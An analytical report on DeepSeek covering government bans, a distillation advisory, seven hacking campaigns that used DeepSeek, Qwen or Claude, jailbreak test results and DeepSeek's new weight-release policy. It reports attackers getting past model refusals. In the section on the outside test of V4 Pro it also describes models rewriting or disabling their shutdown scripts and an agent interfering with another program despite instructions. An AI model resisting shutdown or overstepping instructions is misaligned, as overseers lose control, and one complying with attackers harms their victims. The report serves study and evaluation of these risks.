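The phrase "developed using" is the vaguest and most far-reaching part of the order. According to a report reposted in Slashdot's *US Bans DeepSeek From Government Use* (2026), it is unclear whether the phrase means a product that still sends requests to a DeepSeek model or any program whose author once had DeepSeek help write the code. On the second reading, an agency might have to remove a calendar app because a programmer had used R1 to fix a bug in it. That would be very hard to enforce, since finished code doesn't usually show which model helped write it.

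The many models derived from R1 make this harder. R1 1776, Perplexity's retrained version, is surely a product developed using DeepSeek. It is less clear whether the order covers an American model that was trained on a few thousand of R1's mathematics answers. The developer may not have kept a record of those answers.

The same report suggests that agencies could use DeepSeek by accident through gateways such as OpenRouter, which offer many companies' models through one connection, because OpenRouter "routes requests to the best available providers for your model." But that phrase seems to describe choosing a company to run the model a customer has already picked, which wouldn't switch the customer to DeepSeek. The real risk is that a customer who chooses a DeepSeek model without restricting the provider might not notice which country receives the text, since both an American company and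 DeepSeek itself may offer that model through a gateway.

### Distillation and dependence

On 8 September 2026, the US National Security Agency, CISA and the FBI issued a joint advisory on distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, the agencies accused DeepSeek and five other Chinese companies of extracting "billions of tokens" from leading American models over millions of exchanges since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness".

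Millions of exchanges could be useful for training even if six companies shared them unevenly, since DeepSeek made its six small versions of R1 with about 800,000 training examples. The start date also fits OpenAI's suspicion, voiced within days of R1's release, that DeepSeek had trained on answers from OpenAI's models. The summary doesn't give DeepSeek's share of the exchanges, so the total can't show how much R1 relied on American models.

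The advisory is mostly about unfair competition. Its complaint would be just as serious if DeepSeek's models were safe and all their data stayed in the United States. It is relevant to misuse in one way, because a company that copies an ability from a rival doesn't have to copy the rival's safeguards. DHS could not have relied on the advisory because it signed its order more than six weeks earlier.

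On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees issued a report on American companies that use Chinese open-weight models (*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*, The Record, November 2026). The chairs named Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the programming tool Cursor as examples. They acknowledged that companies choose these models because they are cheap, effective and easy to customise, but called the trend a security risk and warned that replacing the models later would take years. They wanted to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American open models as an alternative.

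The chairs' worry about dependence is reasonable, but the comparison with earlier Chinese technology is only partly right. A telephone network built on Huawei's equipment needs Huawei for parts and updates, whereas a company that has downloaded a model can keep running it whatever DeepSeek or the Chinese government does. The company could still lose access to the next version, and it might by then have built its products on the assumption that it would get one. The best remedy is a good American open model, which the chairs also recommended.

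### Which fears the measures answer

The table lists the restrictions by date. "Data" means that the authority was worried about where users' information goes and who can demand it.

| Measure | Date | Legal ground | Stated concern | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy: processing of users' data | 30 January 2025 | GDPR | Data | Apparently in force |
| Texas: state devices | 31 January 2025 | Governor's order | Data, Chinese ownership | Apparently in force |
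| Taiwan: public sector | 31 January to 3 February 2025 | Government information-security rules | Data | Apparently in force |
| Australia: government systems | 4 February 2025 | Protective Security Policy Framework | Security, data | Apparently in force |
| South Korea: three ministries | February 2025 | Ministries' own decisions | Data | Apparently in force |
| New York: state devices and networks | 10 February 2025 | Governor's order | Data, censorship | Apparently in force |
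| Virginia: state devices and networks | 11 February 2025 | Executive Order 46 | Data, security flaws, jailbreaks | Apparently in force |
| South Korea: new downloads | 15 February 2025 | Personal Information Protection Act | Data | Lifted 28 April 2025 |
| US Commerce Department: devices | March 2025 | Instruction to staff | Security of its systems | In force |
| Berlin: request to app stores | 27 June 2025 | GDPR, Digital Services Act | Data | Left to Apple and Google |
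| US intelligence agencies: national security systems | December 2025 | Act of Congress | Security of those systems | In force |
| US civilian agencies: purchases and systems, except national security and compartmented intelligence systems | 24 July 2026 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act | Data, possible malware | In force, with annual review |

In explaining their bans, only Virginia mentioned jailbreaks, only New York mentioned censorship, and no government mentioned biological weapons. The governments were acting on the disloyalty argument, mainly the part about user data, which was the best-supported part because DeepSeek itself had disclosed where the data went.

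Bans of this kind could not reach the copies of R1 that people already had, so they don't show that officials thought the misuse argument was wrong. The measures would look much the same if R1 had refused every harmful request.

The bans can still matter a great deal for the people they cover, because the data risk is real and easy to avoid. An official who can't use DeepSeek can choose from several better American chatbots.

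### Should a data argument cover weights on American servers?

The DHS order would apply even if an American company downloaded a DeepSeek model, ran it in a data centre in Virginia and sold the service to the Department of Agriculture. In that case, the prompts would never leave the country, DeepSeek wouldn't learn that the service existed, and China's intelligence law would give Beijing no power over the American company. The Dispute Index notes that the order is broader than DHS's discussion of the hosted service.

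The data argument fails in this case because the data doesn't reach a place where the Chinese state can demand it. The argument from the iPhone app's flaws also fails, because the Department of Agriculture isn't using the app.

The best defence of the order is that a total ban is simpler to enforce than a partial one. An agency often can't see how a supplier's product works inside, and where a model runs can change quickly. A supplier might move to DeepSeek's own interface because it is cheap, or use a gateway that sometimes sends requests there, without telling the agency or even realising it. Under a partial ban, DHS would have to check the route of every request. Agencies lose little from a total ban because they have other good models, and an agency with an unusual need could apply for an exception.

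This argument has merit, but it is weaker than it seems, because finding out whether a product contains a DeepSeek model is about as hard as finding out where the model runs. In both cases the agency mostly depends on the supplier's word, so a dishonest supplier could break either rule. The total ban helps mainly when honest suppliers lose track of their own systems, and a requirement to use only named American hosts would catch most of those mistakes too.

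Agent hijacking is a better argument for the ban. CAISI found that agents built on R1-0528 were much easier to hijack than agents built on the best American models. A hijacked agent could leak an agency's data as easily from an American server as from a Chinese one. But OpenAI's open model gpt-oss was not much safer, and the Chinese model GLM-5.2 later resisted every public attack CAISI tried. The sensible response is a security standard for all models, which some DeepSeek models would fail and some Chinese models might pass.

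General distrust of Chinese models also doesn't easily explain why the order names only DeepSeek and its affiliates. Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai are subject to the same Chinese laws, and they also publish models that American companies run on their own machines. If the danger lies in weights trained by a company that the Chinese government can command, a civilian agency is no safer with Alibaba's Qwen than with R1. The law deals with one supplier at a time, so DHS may get to the others later. The House chairs' proposal is at least consistent on this point.

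A broad ban could also interfere with government testing. CAISI, which downloads DeepSeek models and runs them for testing, is part of the Commerce Department, a civilian agency. Unless it is already exempt, it would presumably need an exception to continue. The law on intelligence systems allows for research, and DHS could have done the same.

DHS could have met all its concerns about data by banning DeepSeek's app, website and interface and requiring suppliers to certify that they run any DeepSeek model on approved American servers. To justify its broader order, DHS needs a reason to distrust the weights themselves, and the only one it has published is that they "may contain malware".

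## What misuse has been documented?

By December 2026, security researchers had documented at least seven hacking operations in which attackers used a Chinese open-weight model against real targets. Six involved DeepSeek's models and one involved Alibaba's Qwen. The attackers broke into hundreds of firewalls and stole government data and medical records. But in four of the six DeepSeek cases, they also used Anthropic's Claude. None of the reports seems to identify R1 as the model used. Nobody appears to have linked a Chinese open model to a mass-casualty attack. Quieter misuse is much harder to rule out, because someone who runs a model privately leaves no logs with its developer.

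### What counts as documented

A case counts as documented misuse here if it has a named source, an identified model, a real target or victim, and some sign of what the model contributed. This excludes laboratory tests, because nobody was attacked. It also excludes fake DeepSeek installers that carry malware, which have real victims but use only DeepSeek's name, not its model.

TeamT5, a Taiwanese research firm, said that Chinese state-affiliated hackers had more than doubled their attacks since they started using AI, according to Deccan Chronicle's *China’s Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026). TeamT5 considers DeepSeek popular with these hackers, but it couldn't always tell which model they had used. Attacks might also have increased for other reasons, such as new orders from the state, so this well-known claim doesn't show that DeepSeek caused the increase.

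Reuters reported in 2025 that Chinese military bodies were seeking systems built on DeepSeek, and that the state-owned arms maker Norinco had shown a vehicle that used DeepSeek's models. This worries China's rivals, but it involves no known victim. China's armed forces could have used DeepSeek's models even if the company had never released any weights.

### Six hundred firewalls

The case with the most break-ins began on 11 January 2026. Over the next five and a half weeks, a Russian-speaking person or small group got into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls, made by the American company Fortinet, in more than 55 countries. Amazon's security staff investigated and reported in AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* that the attackers had used login pages that the owners had left open to the internet with weak passwords, and had not exploited any flaw in the firewalls'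 software. In several organisations the attackers then stole complete databases of account credentials. They also looked for backup servers, which criminals often disable before demanding a ransom.

Amazon rated the attackers' skill as low to medium. The attackers had AI write their tools and plan their attacks, and once gave a model the full layout of a victim's network and asked how to get further into it. Amazon judged that they had operated at a scale that would previously have required a much larger and more skilled team.

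This is the best evidence of uplift in any of the seven cases, but it is an expert's judgement with no control group, and criminals were guessing passwords in bulk long before chatbots existed. The uplift was also limited. The attackers mostly failed when a target had patched its software or when conditions differed from the AI's plan, and they moved on to easier victims.

Amazon said the attackers used at least two commercial AI providers, but didn't name them. CyberInsider, covering an investigation by the security company Hunt.io, named DeepSeek and Claude, and reported that the attackers' system had processed 2,516 targets in 106 countries. According to a separate analysis relayed by Cyberwarzone, the attackers used DeepSeek to plan attacks and Claude for other jobs. DeepSeek probably played a substantial part, but nobody has worked out how well the attackers would have done with only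 one of the two.

### DeepSeek and Claude together

Other attackers combined models from the same two developers. In June 2026 Hunt.io found 13 servers in Hong Kong holding victims' source code and the hackers' own logs. SC Media's *Chinese actors leverage AI tools for automated cyberattacks* (2026) reports that the hackers stole employee data from a Thai government system and breached an Afghan system for citizens' complaints. They also attacked a chemical manufacturer and a telecoms firm in Taiwan.

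According to Deepwatch, an American security company, the hackers used DeepSeek V4 Pro for reasoning and Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to carry out the resulting steps. Deepwatch attributes the campaign "with high confidence to suspected Chinese state-sponsored operators", so it is unclear how confident the company is about the state sponsorship.

In October 2026 CrowdStrike described four more hacking groups, active between May and August. The groups mostly used Claude, but Bot Mutiny's summary, *CrowdStrike Says Four Hacking Groups Used Claude and DeepSeek Models* (2026), lists specific DeepSeek models for two of them. One of the two, which worked in Spanish and English, broke into at least 15 Argentine health care organisations and apparently stole medical records from at least one of them. The other, which worked in Chinese, relied mainly on Claude Opus 4.8 and broke into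 government targets in Brazil and Colombia.

CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers said none of these attacks used new vulnerabilities. The groups quickly went after large numbers of common, preventable weaknesses. They mostly used older models. Meyers compared this to how legitimate businesses save money.

DeepSeek's low cost may be a bigger part of its appeal to attackers than its weak refusals. *Agentic AI helps hackers level up, even without detailed instructions* (Geller, 2026) reports that CrowdStrike concluded the main obstacle to running more of these attacks was the token budget, not the engineering. If so, a cheap model helps attackers even if it refuses as often as an expensive one.

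### Vapor Panda

The largest espionage case came in October 2026. CrowdStrike said that Vapor Panda, a hacking group it links to China, had targeted more than 200 organisations, including foreign ministries on several continents and American semiconductor and defence companies. The group used ARTEX, a program that directs many AI agents at once, and ran it mainly with DeepSeek.

Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026) reports that CrowdStrike confirmed the hackers had been active inside nine organisations. That is less than 5% of those targeted, though there may be others CrowdStrike doesn't know about. In one intrusion, the planning agents alone took in about 1.4 billion tokens, or roughly a billion words, although much of this was probably the same material read repeatedly.

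A person still directed the agents and stepped in at important points. In an attack on a Greek government body, the operator supplied old login keys, which an agent used to read people's mail.

Vapor Panda had been spying on governments since 2021, so it already knew how to break into a ministry. KIberblick's *ARTEX* (2026), a German account of the report, says the group probably wanted to carry out more break-ins in less time without changing its mission. People had feared a different kind of uplift from R1, that it would give beginners the abilities of experts.

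This account comes entirely from CrowdStrike, and no government or victim has confirmed it. CrowdStrike also says that the operators told their agents to look for machines without its security software, a claim that could help the company sell that software.

ARTEX shows how little a developer can do after releasing a tool openly. The developer withdrew it on 8 October, nine days before CrowdStrike first saw this campaign. The FBI later warned that modified copies and a paid edition were still in use, according to YAC News' *ARTEX AI hacking tool copies still circulate, FBI alert says* (2026). One copy contained a backdoor, so some of its users may have been hacked.

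ARTEX works with different models, so an attack that uses it doesn't necessarily involve DeepSeek. The Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure said the tool was behind an attack on its own network in September 2026, in which an AI agent gained full control within 12 minutes. Bot Mutiny's account doesn't identify the model, so the case isn't evidence for or against DeepSeek's involvement.

### Malware that asked Qwen for instructions

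The earliest of the seven cases is the only one involving Qwen. In July 2025 CERT-UA, the Ukrainian government's computer emergency team, found malware called LAMEHUG that attackers had emailed to government bodies in a file disguised as a ministry document. Security Affairs' *LameHug* explains that the malware sent written descriptions of tasks through the model-sharing company Hugging Face to Qwen2.5-Coder, which turned them into computer commands. CERT-UA linked the attack with moderate confidence to APT28, a Russian state hacking group.

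MITRE's *LAMEHUG* (2026), an entry in an American catalogue of hacking methods, describes LAMEHUG as the first known malware to use a language model directly in an attack. However, a competent programmer could have written the commands in advance. OffSeq's *Analyzing LAMEHUG* describes the malware as an apparent proof of concept. The case is good evidence that a state group tried an open Chinese model, but it is weak evidence that the model did much harm, because the accounts don't establish how much the attackers stole.

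### An agent that broke into nothing

A hacker in Zhuhai, China, gave DeepSeek far more independence, with worse results. The hacker connected it to Hermes Agent, an open-source program that lets a model operate a computer, and sent it orders through the messaging app Telegram. Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, recovered the log of a session from 7 May 2026.

The agent tried to break into one kind of software, failed, and decided it wasn't worth pursuing. It then researched ten other product families and picked one with 25,209 exposed systems in China. It sampled about 100 of these and found three running vulnerable versions, but couldn't break into any of the three. The hacker had more success with manual attacks, obtaining data from three organisations and running commands on 11 other systems.

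The agent also exposed the whole operation. When the hacker asked it to share files, it made the entire working folder public, including target lists and access keys.

Unit 42 wrote that the agent's margin of failure was narrow. That could be right even though the agent succeeded at nothing, because a sample of 100 is small. If 3% of the systems had been open to attack, a random sample of 100 would contain none of them about 5% of the time. So the agent's failure is compatible with as many as 750 systems in China that it could have broken into if it had kept going.

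The table lists the seven cases. The two groups in Bot Mutiny's October summary have separate rows.

| Date | Attacker | Models | Use | Harm | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Probably APT28 (Russia) | Qwen2.5-Coder | Writing commands for malware | Ukrainian government bodies targeted, losses unclear | Security Affairs, MITRE |
| January–February 2026 | Russian-speaking criminals | DeepSeek, Claude | Planning attacks, writing tools | More than 600 firewalls breached, credentials stolen | AWS, CyberInsider |
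| May 2026 | Hacker in Zhuhai | DeepSeek | Choosing and attacking targets | None from the AI's attacks | Unit 42 |
| May–August 2026 | Spanish- and English-speaking group | Claude, DeepSeek V4 Pro | Running attacks | At least 15 Argentine health care organisations breached | Bot Mutiny |
| May–August 2026 | Chinese-speaking group | Claude, DeepSeek Chat | Reconnaissance, running attacks | Government targets breached in Brazil and Colombia | Bot Mutiny |
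| Found June 2026 | Suspected Chinese state hackers | DeepSeek V4 Pro, Claude | Reasoning (DeepSeek), carrying out steps (Claude) | Thai government data stolen, Afghan system breached | SC Media, Deepwatch |
| October 2026 | Vapor Panda (linked to China) | DeepSeek, one unidentified model | Directing many attacks at once | Nine organisations breached, more than 200 targeted | Bot Mutiny |

### Did missing safeguards make the difference?

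None of the seven cases clearly involves an attacker whom a better-guarded model had refused, a DeepSeek model that complied, and harm that followed. A case would need all three to show that DeepSeek's weak safeguards led to the harm.

The Zhuhai case comes closest. Unit 42 thinks the hacker probably chose DeepSeek for its minimal safety controls. OpenAI confirmed that its safeguards had refused requests and that it had disabled an account it believed was the hacker's. DeepSeek's model then complied with the hacker's requests, but its attacks failed.

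The hacker had also set up OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, to work in folders that Unit 42 linked to the successful attacks. The chat logs are missing, so nobody outside OpenAI can say what Codex did there. It is quite possible that Codex, which has safeguards, contributed to the real thefts and that the model without safeguards did not.

The hacker had other reasons to prefer DeepSeek, including direct access. The hacker reached the American tools through an intermediary to avoid being traced. The recovered Claude sessions contained only connection tests and similar housekeeping, so they don't show whether Claude would have refused to attack anyone. BigGo ファイナンス's *中国系国家ハッカー、DeepSeek AI活用で攻撃量が倍増＝研究者* (2026), a Japanese summary of TeamT5's findings, lists performance, low cost and relatively weak restrictions on hacking as reasons Chinese hackers like DeepSeek, but doesn't rank them.

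Attackers also often got past models' safeguards. All four groups in CrowdStrike's October report did so. Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research group, studied AI chat logs that hackers had accidentally left online and found that most of the hackers got models to comply without any sophisticated method. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) notes that these were mostly closed models.

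Talos did see safeguards make a hacker's work harder. One person with little technical knowledge, who seemed to control almost 2,000 hijacked Android televisions, had a model write a tool for flooding websites with traffic. The model objected repeatedly only after it had written the basic tool, and the hacker then had to keep arguing with it to get anything fixed. Another hacker gave up on a model that refused and switched to an uncensored one, which did the job immediately. This is the clearest example of a missing safeguard changing the outcome, although Talos's account of the switch doesn't name the models or a victim.

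The best argument that DeepSeek's weak safeguards mattered is that the attackers tended to use several models. Meyers told WIRED, "The models don't all have equivalent guardrails and protections, even from one company," and the groups exploited the differences. An attacker with one permissive model can use a stricter, more capable one for everything that looks innocent, so a single lax developer could make every other developer's safeguards less effective. The published accounts don't show that the hackers gave DeepSeek the jobs Claude had refused, though that would be a sensible way to divide the work.

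Better safeguards would probably have changed nothing in the LAMEHUG case. The malware used the model to produce commands for collecting files and information about a computer, and administrators ask for similar commands every day.

### Downloaded weights hardly appear

None of the seven cases clearly involves a private copy of the kind that worried critics in January 2025. The Zhuhai hacker used DeepSeek's own paid interface, so DeepSeek could in principle have refused the requests or closed the account. LAMEHUG depended on Hugging Face's servers. Amazon's investigators referred to commercial providers in the firewall case, and CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) describes the group's models as DeepSeek "and another commercial LLM". That wording suggests a hosted service but doesn't prove there was one.

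This makes sense because the full models need expensive machines, while a hosted service is cheap. Criminals who sell AI tools to other criminals also seem to rely on hosted services. ThreatDown (2026), a security company's report, examined their online shops and found that most sold access to mainstream models, sometimes with a jailbreak added. Some shops took customers' money and disappeared. The services in the shops' technical records included those of DeepSeek and Alibaba, but also Anthropic and xAI.

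Nobody can recall open weights, but so far that has made little visible difference. A hosted DeepSeek model with better safeguards and closer monitoring might have hindered several of these attackers. They could then have downloaded the weights, but that would have taken money and time.

### The record of closed American models

Closed models have at least as long a record of misuse. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that one criminal had used Claude Code to steal data from 17 organisations and extort them. The criminal had it analyse the data and write ransom demands, some for more than $500,000. SmarterArticles' *No Attacker, No Provider* (2026) reports that the campaign lasted about three months and that Anthropic stopped it only after it had done serious damage.

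In November 2025 Anthropic described a larger campaign by hackers it believed were working for the Chinese state. The company estimated that Claude had done 80 to 90 percent of the work and that people were needed for perhaps four to six important decisions per campaign, as Futurism's *You're a Red Teamer, Claude* reported. The hackers had about 30 targets in North America, Europe and Asia, according to OSS Malta's *AI-Fueled Cyberattack*.

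Vapor Panda's campaign looks like a bigger version of that one, run mainly on DeepSeek about a year later. If attackers moved to open models as these became good enough, we would expect a delay of roughly this length, since CAISI estimates V4 Pro's lag at eight months. With only two campaigns to compare, the timing could also be a coincidence.

In October 2026, CrowdStrike's *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026) reported that an attacker using ARTEX had stolen data from South Korean financial institutions. Bot Mutiny's coverage says the attacker used agents running on Claude, a closed model.

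OpenAI's best-known recent case involved propaganda. According to The Record's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (October 2026), Russian operators used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents, and some of their claims spread far enough to draw official denials. Iranian operators invented seven journalists, and about a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 articles under their names. OpenAI found these operators because they were its customers. If they had used a private copy of an open model, outsiders might still have spotted the fake journalists, but probably would not have detected the use of AI.

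Anthropic looks for misuse on its service and publishes some of what it finds, so a developer that did neither would appear to have a cleaner record. Attackers also have good reason to choose the most capable model, which was usually American. For both reasons, the number of reports doesn't show that Claude is more dangerous than DeepSeek. The comparison does show that hackers could do all of this without DeepSeek. Its models probably made some operations cheaper and easier, but none of the seven cases depended on an ability that only a Chinese model had.

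### How much misuse goes unseen?

Investigators learned about most of these seven cases through luck, so the small number found in almost two years doesn't show that there has been little harm. In at least five of the six DeepSeek cases, the attackers had left their own servers or files exposed on the internet. More careful attackers wouldn't appear in the table. If investigators find one campaign in 20, the six known DeepSeek cases would mean about 120 real ones, but nobody knows whether that rate is close to correct.

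Private use is harder still to detect. ThreatDown counted more than 22 million downloads in 30 days for open models with labels such as "uncensored", and noted that running them locally leaves nothing to monitor. Talos couldn't have corrected for this in its study, because it relied largely on logs left by tools such as Claude Code. A criminal who used only a private model would have been much less likely to appear in the study.

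The 22 million figure doesn't show that criminals are using these models. One person or automated system can download the same model many times, and plenty of people want an uncensored model for fiction, security research or to avoid lectures. ThreatDown also sells protection against cybercrime. SecDev's *The New Attack Surface* claims more specifically that there is growing evidence of advanced criminal and state groups either jailbreaking commercial services or running open models themselves. Those groups are the most able to pay for the machines and the least likely to leave a server open.

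How much this matters depends on the harm. An attack that killed many people would be public whatever model the attacker had used, and investigators would search the attacker's computers. No such attack involving a Chinese open model is publicly known, so one very probably hasn't happened. A large theft or a ransomware attack on a hospital would usually come to light as well, but the victim would see a ransom note and locked files, with no sign of which model the attacker had used. Spies try to keep even the break-in secret. A convincing scam email written with DeepSeek looks like one written with ChatGPT or by a person with good English.

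It is therefore reasonable to conclude that open Chinese models haven't caused a catastrophe, but not that they have caused little crime or espionage. They could have contributed to thousands of frauds and many break-ins without anyone being able to show it. This is also true of closed models, to a lesser degree, because their developers see only their own customers and don't have to publish everything they find.

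The absence of a catastrophe is also weaker evidence about the future than it seems. If open models created an intolerable 10% chance of a mass-casualty attack each year, the chance of no attack between R1's release and early December 2026, a little under 1.9 years, would still be about 82% (0.9 to the power of 1.9). The trial in which beginners gained little from better models than R1 is stronger evidence that R1's own risk was low.

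The most capable open models have also had very little time to cause harm. DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 all came out in 2026, and six of the seven cases date from that year. For most of the period since January 2025, the open Chinese models available for misuse were much weaker.

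## How DeepSeek responded

DeepSeek responded slowly, but it did change. In September 2025 it published safety tests confirming that people could easily jailbreak a downloaded copy of R1. It later paid a Beijing consultancy to evaluate its current model, and the consultancy published a critical evaluation in November 2026. On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek issued a policy under which it may withhold the weights of its most dangerous models. The policy answers much of the main complaint about R1, but DeepSeek judges its own models, and the policy's standard loosens as DeepSeek's rivals improve. DeepSeek attributes the policy to the growing ability of AI models, and there is no direct evidence that outside pressure or Chinese rules prompted it.

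### The safety tests in *Nature*

*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) appeared in *Nature* eight months after R1's release. Its supplement contains a long safety report. According to tech360.tv, Fang Liang, an expert member of China's AI Industry Alliance, said the paper gave more "granular" detail about DeepSeek's testing.

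DeepSeek first ran R1 on six public safety benchmarks. R1 averaged 95.0 out of 100 with the server-side filter and 85.9 without it, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 94.6 and GPT-4o 92.2. R1's whole drop without the filter came from HarmBench, where its score fell from 89.3 to 35.0. On the other five benchmarks, R1 and GPT-4o both averaged 96.1. When DeepSeek scored only R1's final answers, without the reasoning, the unfiltered HarmBench score rose to 58.0. Much of the harmful material was therefore in the reasoning, which anyone running a private copy can read.

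For its own test, DeepSeek wrote 20 questions in Chinese on each of 28 subjects, from gambling to academic ethics, and translated them into English. It concluded that R1 "performs exceptionally well" on questions about illegal and criminal behaviour. That is true only of the filtered service, which gave unsafe answers to 6.6% of those questions. Without the filter, R1 gave unsafe answers to 28.9%, the highest rate among the six models tested.

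DeepSeek also translated its questions into 50 languages. R1 scored 85.9% with the filter and 74.2% without it, compared with 88.3% for Claude and 75.2% for GPT-4o. But a refusal earned four points out of five, so a service that refused every question would have scored 80%.

In the most revealing test, DeepSeek combined its questions with jailbreaks drawn at random from a collection of 2,232. The table shows each model's share of unsafe answers and the share of jailbroken questions that the model or its filter rejected.

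| Model | Unsafe, plain questions | Unsafe, with jailbreaks | Rejected, with jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 9.0% | 12.1% | 79.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7% | 26.2% | 21.9% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 13.8% | 29.7% | 25.2% |
| GPT-4o | 22.0% | 30.4% | 57.3% |
| V3 without filter | 17.6% | 36.4% | 8.9% |
| V3 with filter | 5.3% | 2.3% | 46.5% |
| R1 without filter | 25.2% | 85.9% | 1.9% |
| R1 with filter | 8.5% | 4.3% | 87.3% |

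Guo and colleagues rate R1's own safety as "moderate" and comparable to GPT-4o's. That is fair for plain questions, where chance could explain the gap between the two models, but not for jailbreaks, which produced unsafe answers from unfiltered R1 almost three times as often as from GPT-4o.

DeepSeek said that open models do worse under jailbreaks because local copies have no filter. This can't be the whole explanation, because V3 without its filter gave unsafe answers less than half as often as R1, and the two share a base model. Something in R1's later training apparently made it more vulnerable to these jailbreaks. Zhou and colleagues had found the opposite with a different set of jailbreaks, so the result may not apply to jailbreaks in general.

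DeepSeek deserves some credit for publishing such a bad number about its own model. It also published the instructions its filter gives V3, and advised companies that run R1 to build a similar filter. This helps companies that want a safe product, but does nothing to stop someone who downloads R1 to misuse it.

The safety report also says little about the most serious fears. DeepSeek counted unsafe answers but didn't measure whether R1 made it easier for anyone to build a biological weapon, or how well it could hack. tech360.tv says DeepSeek had previously evaluated "frontier risks", the usual term for such dangers, but the safety report contains no results of that kind.

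### An outside test of V4 Pro

DeepSeek's next step, more than a year later, was to commission a test of the August 2026 version of V4 Pro. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) compares it with the April version and with GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, designed and ran the tests itself, for a fee that did not depend on the results. Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control*, reported that DeepSeek agreed not to review, change or block the findings.

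Concordia AI found that the model was much safer than the April version. The model could help people find and exploit software flaws, but it couldn't carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. It scored above human baselines on some biology tests and might help with practical problems such as troubleshooting lab work. It refused to help with harmful persuasion more often than its predecessor did, but less often than the other models.

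The result that drew the most attention concerned shutdown. In tests without external guardrails (filters and similar protections outside the weights), the model rewrote its shutdown script in 40% of relevant cases. With guardrails, it did so in 12%. The lower rate applies to a protected service, and anyone running a private copy without protections should expect a rate closer to 40%.

But Concordia AI warned that the model often recognised this test as a test, which makes both figures hard to interpret. They could be too high if the model treats an obvious test as a puzzle in which disabling the script is an acceptable move, or too low if it behaves better when its output suggests that it has detected a test.

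A separate Chinese group got a similar result with a different model. Reuters' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) describes an evaluation by Fangcun AI, whose core members come from Tsinghua University. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash disabled shutdown software in 39% of tests after a warning of imminent shutdown. Explicit instructions to allow shutdown reduced the rate to 2%.

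That drop suggests the model put finishing its task above a shutdown warning, and had no strong tendency to resist shutdown as such. Fangcun interpreted its results similarly. In another test, the model stopped a different agent's program to free up memory, despite instructions not to interfere. This is worrying in an agent with access to real computers, even if the cause is only excessive persistence.

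V4 Pro's weak point was still jailbreaks. In Concordia AI's tests, attacks that adapted to the model's replies lowered its safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the type of risk. Guardrails raised the scores under attack by 18.2 to 47.3 points. DeepSeek had improved the model, but much of its protection was still in software that people who download the model don't get.

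DeepSeek paid for this evaluation, which is a reason for some caution. But a consultancy trying to please its client would hardly have emphasised the 40% figure. DeepSeek also had little to gain from a flattering report on V4 Pro's weights, because anyone can download them and repeat many of the tests.

### The policy of 3 December 2026

DeepSeek had long treated open release as normal. In an undated explanation of how its models work, it wrote, "we publicly release all model weights". The new policy keeps the general commitment to open weights but no longer extends it to every model, because some future models may not qualify.

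The policy covers four domains:

1. cyberattacks
2. chemical and biological harm
3. harmful manipulation, such as deceiving or persuading people on a large scale
4. loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably steer, modify or shut down a model

According to 赵 (2026), in the Beijing News report *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”*, DeepSeek asks in each domain what a model can do, whether it is inclined to do it, and whether the available protections reduce the risk to an acceptable level. The difference between ability and inclination matters because a model that can deceive people but rarely does is less dangerous than one that does so regularly.

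DeepSeek then compares the model with the strongest open-weight model and the leading closed models. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026), it compares them separately in each domain rather than by an overall ranking. The comparison puts the model in one of three tiers. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) gives the most detailed account of each tier's conditions.

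| Tier | The model's ability in a domain | Conditions for releasing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open model | Pass the standard safety assessment |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open model, but below the leading closed models | Red-line analysis, measures to reduce the risk, consideration of a phased release, approval by the ethics committee |
| L3 | At or above the leading closed models | Red-line analysis showing a documented safety margin, approval by the ethics committee |

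A red line is a level of risk that DeepSeek says it won't accept. The red-line analysis estimates how much risk remains after all protections. The safety margin is the difference between this remaining risk and the red line.

DeepSeek must also test a model in all four domains without server-side filters before releasing its weights at any tier. It approves the hosted service separately, so a model may be safe enough for the app but still fail the test for public download.

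The ethics committee must have at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* says they come from DeepSeek's management, security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and the committee may invite outside experts when necessary. The staff who evaluate a model must be organisationally independent of those who manage its release. But the committee consists mostly of insiders, and some of their teams would benefit from a quick launch.

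### One model, step by step

Suppose DeepSeek trains a model called Heron, which is excellent at hacking but mediocre at every other dangerous task. The scores below are invented, and a higher score means more dangerous ability. The policy has no single scale like this.

| Domain | Heron | Strongest open model | Leading closed model | Heron's tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 72 | 55 | 70 | L3 |
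| Chemical and biological harm | 48 | 60 | 75 | L1 |
| Harmful manipulation | 40 | 50 | 58 | L1 |
| Loss of control | 30 | 45 | 52 | L1 |

Heron averages 47.5, below the strongest open model's 52.5, so it would have seemed easy to release based on an overall ranking. Under the policy, however, its hacking ability alone is enough to hold back the weights, because DeepSeek can't release the model without that ability.

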